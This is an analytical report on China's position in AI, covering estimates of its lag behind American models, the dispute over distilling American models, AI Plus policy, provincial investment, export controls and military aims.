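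CAISI is not a neutral party. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI settled its list of tests before it had results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. A better complaint is that CAISI counts each of five subject areas equally, even though a single set of puzzles made up the whole of abstract reasoning for V4 Pro.

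Later Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the June 2026 model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, level with an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in hacking. Small testing decisions affect such results. CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu supplied for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*.

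| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| Recorded Future | Chinese and American models, May 2025 | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
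| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, November 2026 | 2 months |

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 uses votes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The ratings of the best American and Chinese models were a few per cent apart. A gap of 3% on a rating of 1,500 would mean that voters preferred the American model about 56% of the time. That is nearly equal performance on the questions people ordinarily ask, but few of those questions are hard enough to separate two strong models.

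All of these methods measure the lag from when outsiders can first use or test an American model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, scored 57%. Leaving out Mythos Preview would cut the American lead over GLM-5.2 from 36 percentage points to 20. If an American company keeps a model in-house for three months, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one, unless Chinese companies hold theirs back for as long.

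China could also stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year. More recently it has risen faster, from 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latter figure in *The Epoch Brief*. A seven-month lag equalled about 8 points at the old pace and equals about 12 at the new one.

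Two or three months fairly describes the lag for someone choosing a chatbot. The estimates of six months or more seem more relevant to the argument about catastrophe, because Chinese models trail most on the capabilities that worry people, such as hacking and working independently for long stretches.

### Where the newest Chinese models stand

In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed very close to the best AI models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. He said no model with open weights, or about to have them, had come so close to the top before.

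Kimi K3.1 Pro did less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave it long jobs to do. The ranking uses signs of how the work went, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had similarly mixed results in July. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot had published, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But K3 ranked below that model on the Intelligence Index.

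By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's index. The highest, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In January the gap had been 4 points, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, giving 60% of the weight to private questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, so the two gaps are not on the same scale. After the change, the gap widened from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

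Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed, according to Bloomberg, that it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The December ranking does not support that claim. MiniMax-M4 was the top Chinese entry, so Qwen4-Max either scored no higher than 47 or was not listed. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights, so outsiders can test it only through Alibaba's service.

### How often Chinese companies release models

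Individual Chinese companies don't release models unusually often. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek and Anthropic each released new models or updates on six dates in 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3.

American AI companies moved faster than Chinese ones in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) recounts that Chinese companies had released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models since late July, and that people in China were asking whether the country's labs were finished. Moonshot then ended the lull by releasing K3.1 Pro.

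Chinese AI seems to advance quickly largely because so many companies are working on it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens in China. When one Chinese company stalls, another usually has something to announce. CAISI had already found in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese firms were at the domestic frontier.

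Recorded Future judged that China's AI rules probably delay public product launches but are unlikely to hold back research on stronger models, because companies don't have to meet them until they have a public product.

### Why following is faster than leading

Companies that follow the frontier avoid many failed experiments because the leader has already shown that an idea works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and 130 days later DeepSeek matched them with R1. DeepSeek still had to work out a training method, but it knew that a model could get better answers by reasoning at length before replying.

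Followers also get methods from each other. Researchers publish papers, and a company that releases a model's weights usually also lets rivals see its design. Another team can then continue training that model instead of starting from scratch. Recorded Future observed that Chinese companies had become skilled at adopting techniques from both American and domestic competitors. The company that publishes first gives away some of its advantage, but it can use what the others find.

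The chip shortage pushes engineers toward designs that need less calculation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each fragment of text. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, less than 4%. In an ordinary model, each fragment draws on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. Moonshot replaced some of the layers that do this with sparse ones, which use only a selection of the earlier fragments. American companies use such methods too, but a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to look for them.

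Competition over price adds to the pressure. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls the open-model market "brutally competitive" and counts only four substantial providers of closed models. For a time, this competition made Chinese models clearly cheaper. In CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests. That advantage has shrunk, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now costs as much per word as GPT-6.1 Sol. A low price per word also saves little if a model needs far more words to finish a task. In the December ranking, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost an average of $5.08 per task and scored 42, while GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

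None of this helps a company once it has caught up, because it then has nobody to follow. The leaders may also have sources of improvement that are hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training models directly on users' feedback as the first clear technical area where closed companies could dominate. A developer that gives away its weights sees much less of how people use them.

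### The dispute over distillation

The most disputed explanation for China's speed is distillation. A team collects difficult questions, has a stronger model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives several examples. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

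American officials say the practice goes far beyond this. The White House spoke of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the charge in a joint advisory (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) in millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through a grey market of relay services and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

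Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier, which Just Security summarises. Anthropic said that MiniMax alone had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade its own model's answers during training. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically while hiding where the requests came from.

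Chinese responses focus more on denying wrongdoing than on denying distillation. China's embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Distillation isn't illegal, and companies elsewhere do it too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. Chinese government documents encourage the technique but don't tell companies to use it on American models.

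Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers listed it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to an original architecture, which a developer probably could not extract from a rival model's answers.

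Billions of tokens of distilled text are very little next to the trillions in a frontier model's basic training. But the Shanghai team thought it worthwhile to train on fewer than 11,000 well-chosen examples, so a small amount of distilled text may help a lot in the later stages.

The events of autumn 2026 come closest to testing whether Chinese labs depend on distillation. The labs went quiet after American companies strengthened their defences against it, which looked to some like proof that they did. 佘 cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since Moonshot produced it while the defences were up. That isn't conclusive, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned from American models. The next few models that Chinese companies train from scratch will be a better test. If the US official is right, those models should fall further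 behind. The wider gap in December fits that prediction, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

Distillation may also leave weaknesses. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3 well behind American models at developing software attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

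### Users and firms

Chinese consumers have taken up AI quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 and 515 million six months later. DeepSeek suddenly became famous during that period. But use is often shallow. By the end of 2025, 41% of China's internet users asked AI questions, but only 16% used it as an assistant in daily life.

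Much less is known about adoption by firms. The industry ministry's 30% figure for larger manufacturers covers only one date, so it can't show how fast adoption is rising. Recorded Future found that Chinese inventors were filing more patents than Americans for uses of generative AI in many industries, including software, finance and energy. But a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention, and Recorded Future concluded that it was unclear which country was ahead in diffusion.

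Open weights should help AI spread, because a firm can adapt an open model and keep its data on its own machines. But most firms can't run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so a small manufacturer will have to rent it from a cloud company or choose a smaller model. Distillation can transfer a few selected skills from a large model to one that is cheap to run, which is enough for a factory that wants to sort customer complaints or write maintenance reports. Reuters found that Beijing promotes distillation for this purpose in manufacturing.

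### Ding's case that China is slow at diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most assessments overrate China because they focus on invention. He argued this in a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit" and, more generally, in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He points out that electricity and computers made countries richer only after many ordinary firms had learned to use them, which took decades. AI is probably the same kind of technology, so the country that spreads it best will gain the most from it, even if another country invents more of it.

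Spreading a technology takes many competent engineers outside the elite institutions, and close links between researchers and businesses. Ding finds that China does much better on measures of invention, such as research spending and patents, than on measures of diffusion, such as how far businesses have adopted digital tools. He thinks mobile payments and similar consumer successes give a misleading picture of the whole economy. He compares China to the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists but an economy that made poor use of their work. By contrast, the United States in the late nineteenth century was behind Europe in much of science but very good at putting new machines to use.

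One objection is that most of Ding's evidence predates ChatGPT, and Chinese factories have since been installing industrial robots in very large numbers. This is a serious objection if the robots are spread widely. If most of them are in a few thousand large plants, the growth in robots is compatible with Ding's view. We can't tell which is the case from the official figures, because they omit small manufacturers.

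AI may also need fewer specialists than earlier technologies did. A clerk can use a chatbot without training, whereas a factory in 1900 had to be rebuilt around electric motors. This probably explains why consumers adopted AI so fast. The explanation is less convincing for firms, where somebody still has to connect the model to the company's records and machines and check what it does.

Recorded Future agrees with Ding that diffusion will very likely decide who gains most economically and geopolitically, and disagrees only about whether China is behind. Caution on that point seems right for firms, given the available evidence, but Chinese consumers are clearly quick to adopt AI. The argument about diffusion applies to gains that depend on millions of users. If AI's decisive effect came from speeding up AI research, a single company with enough chips could gain that advantage before the rest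 of the economy had adopted anything.

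## How the Chinese state directs AI development

AI Plus went from a slogan to a national programme in August 2025, when the State Council published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The programme is the government's main attempt to get ordinary firms and public bodies to use AI, and Ding thinks China is bad at this. Following the programme from the State Council down to a factory or a city hall shows fairly well how the state steers AI and how much it leaves to others.

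The State Council sent the document to every ministry and provincial government. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials are to encourage many uses of AI in each field, from crop breeding to care for the elderly. The State Council also asks for more public funding, "patient capital" from investors who can wait for their returns, and government purchases of AI products. The document does not specify exactly who must do what. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that regions and institutions can adapt the programme to their own "specific conditions".

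AI Plus had a precedent in Internet Plus, a 2015 programme in which AI was only the 11th item, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A month before the State Council's document came out, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment were still calling AI Plus a "policy meme", meaning a rallying cry that signals what the leaders want and helps people lower down get resources for anything that fits under the heading.

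### What the 70% and 90% targets measure

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035, but gives no numerical target for that goal.

The percentages are adoption rates for "intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", in Geopolitechs' translation of the document, but people often read them as shares of the population. Geopolitechs itself explained the 2027 target as AI becoming a daily necessity for "over 70% of people in China". The summary on the government's English website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), also gives a rate for devices and agents. The devices include AI phones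 and computers, connected cars, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables, so a phone with a built-in assistant may count even if its owner never opens the assistant.

The State Council did not say what the 70% target is a percentage of, and the United States Studies Centre found no guidance on how to measure it. Different measures can give very different results. Suppose people replace a quarter of their phones in a year and 70% of the new ones have AI features. Penetration would be 70% as a share of sales, but that year's sales would add only 17.5 percentage points to penetration as a share of phones in use. Officials will probably be able to report success under some definition, so the target is a poor guide to how many people will use AI.

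### From the ministries to the factories

Ministries then write plans for their own fields. The economic planners and the energy regulator issued *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), and the Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) followed in April 2026. An unusually detailed example is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the ministry issued with seven other agencies. By 2027 they want manufacturing to have:

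- three to five general-purpose AI models in deep use
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in wide use
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy.

These targets are easier to check than a penetration rate, but they are also easier to meet with applications that bring little benefit, because a ministry can count 500 of them without knowing whether any saved a factory money.

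The agencies have much more leverage over central state-owned enterprises, the large companies directly under the national government, than over private manufacturers. Party and government bodies appoint the heads of these enterprises, and the agency that supervises them helped issue the plan. The plan encourages the enterprises to go first and to open their plants for large-scale trials of industrial agents. Private manufacturers instead get visits from teams of experts, lists of good suppliers published by industry bodies, and official assessments of each company's progress.

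The ministry also encourages local governments to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers". With a compute voucher, a local government typically pays part of a company's bill for renting processing power. If the voucher covers 30% of a 1 million yuan bill, the company pays 700,000 yuan. This lets small firms try AI cheaply and brings customers to local data centres. But vouchers do not increase the supply of good chips, so where good chips are scarce, vouchers mainly affect who gets to use them.

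Companies and public bodies often act before anyone orders them to. The Carnegie researchers report that after DeepSeek released R1, state-owned companies and local governments hurried to install its models, doctors used them for treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Similar buyers had rushed to purchase AI after the 2017 plan to demonstrate that they were advancing the national leadership's priorities. Some of these purchases led to real use and others were probably for show, but press releases about the installations look the same in either case.

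### Competition between provinces

Local leaders in China depend on their superiors for promotion and usually have only a few years in a post to impress them. Economists have long attributed part of the country's growth to the resulting competition among these leaders. When Beijing names AI as a priority, building an AI park or data centre becomes a visible way to compete. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives this rivalry as one reason why the number of local investment funds grew rapidly between 2013 and 2018.

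Provinces respond quickly because they compete and don't wait for one another. Liaoning bases its 100-billion-yuan target on heavy industry in Shenyang and technology companies in Dalian, while other provinces try other combinations. Companies can go where they get the best offer, and officials can copy what works elsewhere. A central agency would have to choose among these projects in advance and would often choose badly.

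The same incentives lead to duplication. Suppose ten provinces each build a data centre large enough for a fifth of national demand. Each project may look reasonable to the officials who approve it, but together they would have twice the capacity the country needs. Many government funds are also required or encouraged to invest locally, which makes it harder to put the money into one good project in another province. The officials who approved a project may have left their posts before the bills arrive. The Carnegie researchers note that state companies and local governments were speeding up AI projects despite billions of dollars of debt.

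Data centres are the clearest example of the problem. Chinese media reported around the start of 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Official data from 2026 put 71.4% of racks in use. These figures may not conflict, because they cover different dates and facilities, and a rack in use can hold chips that are mostly idle.

China is short of AI chips, yet some sit idle because computing capacity is not all interchangeable. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of fast, compatible chips in one place. A city that bought a few hundred older ones can't offer that, and it may be too far from the coast to serve users quickly. So part of China's small stock of chips is in places where it helps the leading companies very little.

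Companies start price wars themselves. In May 2024, after DeepSeek offered a model at a very low price, ByteDance undercut its rivals and Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. Local government support can prolong a price war by keeping weaker companies in business. Low prices help AI spread, but they leave companies with less revenue to spend on research.

China's central government is aware of the waste. At a meeting on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Days after the launch of AI Plus, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission warned against disorderly competition in AI and against everyone rushing in at once. In their plans, the State Council also calls for better "supply-demand matching" for compute and better risk management of state investments in AI, and the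 industry ministry calls for a national platform to monitor computing capacity and assign work to it.

But the State Council also asks officials to tolerate trial and error, and its targets still reward them for doing more. A provincial leader therefore has good reason to build a data centre anyway.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

Companies that get state support may have been better to begin with, so plans and press releases can't show whether the support makes them more innovative. The strongest evidence comes from facial recognition, an older branch of AI in which Chinese companies became world leaders. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether police contracts helped these companies make commercial products. A company that builds a police system may get access to huge amounts of street video. It can use the video, or an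 algorithm trained on it, to make software that tracks shoppers in a store. But police work might also leave its engineers less time for commercial products.

They found 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of them, from 2013 to 2019. They couldn't observe how much data a firm received under a contract, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that the local authorities had bought. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They counted each firm's products using software registrations at the industry ministry, and trained a neural network to classify the products as commercial or government.

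The method, called triple differences, compares firms before and after their first police contract, and then compares the change between firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts. In slightly simplified notation, they estimated

yᵢₜ = Σₖ β₁ₖ (Dᵢₜₖ × Richᵢ) + Σₖ β₂ₖ Dᵢₜₖ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. Dᵢₜₖ equals 1 if the firm is k half-years away from its first contract, and Richᵢ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. αₜ removes whatever affects all firms at the same time, such as a national policy, γᵢ removes permanent differences between firms, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. The coefficients β₂ₖ measure the output of firms with data-scarce contracts, and β₁ₖ measure the additional output of firms with data-rich ones.

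A data-rich contract led to about one additional commercial product after a year and 1.9 after three years (95% range roughly 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released more software, about 5.8 extra products in three years, so the extra data explains only part of the growth after a contract. Government products also rose by a further 2.9, or 51.9%, in firms with data-rich contracts, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

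The evidence for a causal effect is fairly convincing. The firms chosen by police in heavily monitored areas were older and better funded, and had released an average of 27 products before the contract, compared with 21 for the others, so the police might simply have chosen better firms. But their lead had not been growing before the contract, and the result barely changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for age, funding and earlier output. They also tested and rejected other explanations, such as connections with local governments. The value of the extra products is less clear, because registration records don't include profit and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time.

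The state may not have intended to help these companies. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI. Officials wanted surveillance, and commercial innovation was a by-product. There's no good reason to expect the same effect for frontier models, because street video is of little use for training a chatbot, and no Chinese ministry has a store of text that gives a language model a comparable advantage.

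### Government venture capital

Local governments also invest in companies through funds. A government agency typically manages each fund and can veto its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. The 2024 study by Beraja, Peng and colleagues covers 1,863 such funds with total capital of $912 billion across all industries. By 2023 the funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, most of it through other funds.

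The study counts as an AI firm any company whose registered business mentions one of a list of terms, including "big data" and "automation". This broad definition covers 1.4 million firms nationwide, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. AI made up 23% of the government funds' investments, only slightly more than the 21% for private funds.

Government funds reached poorer provinces that private funds neglected, and they invested in firms with weaker track records. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, software output at government-backed firms had grown by about 500%, faster than at privately backed firms. This was partly because they started from a lower base, and privately backed firms still had the higher total.

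Among firms that received both government and private money, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treated the government's choice as useful information. They point out that private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when the government's money had arrived through another fund. Investors may have learned that the firm was good, or only that it had connections in government, and either would be a reason to invest.

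This study is descriptive, so it is much weaker evidence than the study of police contracts. Government funds may be good at finding promising firms, or they may invest earlier because their rules require it. The researchers say it is unclear whether the returns justify the spending, and they warn about corruption. From 2019, officials set up an average of 115 new funds a year, less than half the earlier rate, as the economy slowed and Beijing tightened the rules.

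### Swings between promotion and control

The government has changed direction over time. In July 2025 the Carnegie researchers divided its AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. They say it also loosens them when economic growth is weak and tightens them when growth is strong, because a booming economy can absorb the cost of control.

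| Period | Economy and technology | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5%; China gets 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021; Chinese firms lead in facial recognition | Fines, investigations and rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; ChatGPT shows that China is behind | Softer rules and more influence for economic planners |
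| Since early 2025 | Weak economy, but renewed confidence after DeepSeek | Promotion and control together |

Companies can also influence the government, as the 2023 rules for generative AI show. In April the internet regulator published a draft that would have required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which nobody training a model on trillions of words could promise. Scholars held meetings and proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and in July the regulator issued a revised version that adopted many of the suggestions.

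The theory is plausible but hard to test. Technological confidence and growth mostly rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier periods don't show which one Beijing responds to. Since then the two have diverged, and the government has both promoted and regulated AI. AI Plus was a large push for growth. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes the July 2026 measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as a shift from broad principles to detailed rules. The next month the internet regulator, which usually focuses on control, published a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete abroad, which the consultancy Trivium China discussed on its podcast. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

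Sudden swings in government policy are a risk for Chinese companies. In 2020 and 2021 the government went from celebrating its technology companies to fining them, and it wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. An AI company that Beijing favors this year can't be sure of the same treatment in three years, so it has a reason to follow the leaders' wishes before they become rules.

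### Permission to travel, buy and export

The government controls the leading AI companies most directly through its power to restrict them. The Carnegie researchers cite reports that it has told top AI researchers to avoid the United States, in case they give away sensitive information. Authorities in DeepSeek's home province reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The employees who handed in their passports reportedly had information that officials might classify as state secrets. These measures keep knowledge in China, but they also make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues abroad and may discourage talented people from joining a successful company.

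In 2025 Beijing also told China's largest AI firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy Nvidia chips, the United States Studies Centre reports. This immediately made training harder for companies short of compute, which suggests that the government has goals besides reaching the frontier as soon as possible.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, meaning companies could still export them if they follow the rules. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

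The draft treats using a technology differently from transferring it. Foreigners can keep using a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, because the model stays on the Chinese company's servers. The controls apply if the company transfers restricted technology abroad or installs the model on servers there. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, and that companies would get simplified licensing for open-source exports and for their own computing centres overseas. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out.

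These details matter most for open-weight models. A company can't recall published weights, so the government has to decide before release. It had been considering this for months. AsiaOne reported that in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China saw those talks as a possible turning point for how Chinese companies release weights.

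So far the controls look light. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas by 22 October, six days after the draft. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country. The ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

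If Beijing did refuse a company permission to publish a model's weights, it would deprive Chinese rivals, as well as foreign users, of a model to study and build on. Anyone can download published weights, so a company can't release them to China alone. A refusal would also conflict with AI Plus, in which the State Council calls for open-source projects with international influence. The export controls would still let the company train the model, use it internally and sell access to it.

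### Where the label "state-led" fits

Chinese AI is state-led to very different degrees at different stages, and in different senses.

| Stage | Sense of "state-led" that fits best |
|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Permission, loosely used; private companies choose the goals and methods |
| Making AI chips | Money and ownership, along with pressure on companies to buy Chinese |
| Building data centres | Targets and money, largely from local governments |
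| Launching AI services to the public | Permission |
| Use of AI in state companies and offices | Targets, with ownership behind them |
| Use of AI in private firms | Targets and money |
| Sending models and researchers abroad | Permission |

The label "state-led" fits frontier AI development least well. Most of the leading developers are private companies, though DeepSeek has recently taken more state money. Private founders and investors set the goal of matching or beating the best American model, and none of the AI Plus targets described above requires a company to do so by a certain date.

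The US government also steers its AI industry. It decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China and, increasingly, who can rent them elsewhere. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which makes part of the American industry state-led if owning shares in a chip company counts. Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes* describes the deal as a precedent for public ownership in technology.

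The United States Studies Centre thinks Beijing's main advantage is that it can follow a ten-year plan without elections disrupting it. The record of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing launched in 2015, partly supports this. China became a world leader in electric cars, high-speed trains and renewable power. Results were more mixed in aircraft and in computer chips, the input that Chinese AI companies need most. Long-term support seems to have worked best where many companies could compete and learn from building at scale.

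The larger difference from Washington is what the government can forbid. An American company can challenge an export rule in court and criticise it in public, while a Chinese company can lobby, as Baidu did, but has little protection if that fails. The Chinese government could probably stop a model release as quickly as it stopped Ant Group's listing.

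## Which race China is running

China's government, its army and the founders of its AI companies want different things from AI. Officials write mostly about using it in factories and public services and for economic growth. The army wants better weapons and faster decisions. Several founders say they want to build machines at least as capable as people. One model can serve all three purposes, so a Chinese company's progress doesn't by itself show which race the country is running.

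### Economic use

The government's main published aim for AI is economic use. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, points out that China's AI Plus programme doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The programme's most urgent purposes are to raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way, rather than as something like a nuclear weapon, cares more about how many firms use it than about who gets it first.

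Some prominent people outside government agree. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasts China's practical use of AI with what he considers a philosophical American pursuit of AGI, Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more to the country than a grand story about AGI.

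Public plans are weak evidence of intentions, since officials know that foreigners read them. But the government has mostly acted in line with these plans. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably not have told large companies to stop buying Nvidia chips or limited imports of the H200.

### Military advantage

China has wanted military AI for years. The 2017 plan included it, and the government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, predicted that countries whose algorithms find targets and guide precise strikes faster will have the advantage in battle, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026).

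The army's purchases are harder to track. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It mainly bought tools for intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. The estimate predates ChatGPT and is based on published contracts, so it misses secret ones. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The two countries count different things, but there is no sign in these figures of a Chinese military effort many times larger than the American one.

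Exhibitors at a military technology fair in Beijing in May 2026 showed unmanned systems and an AI system for maintenance called Luban, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that leaked documents appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them.

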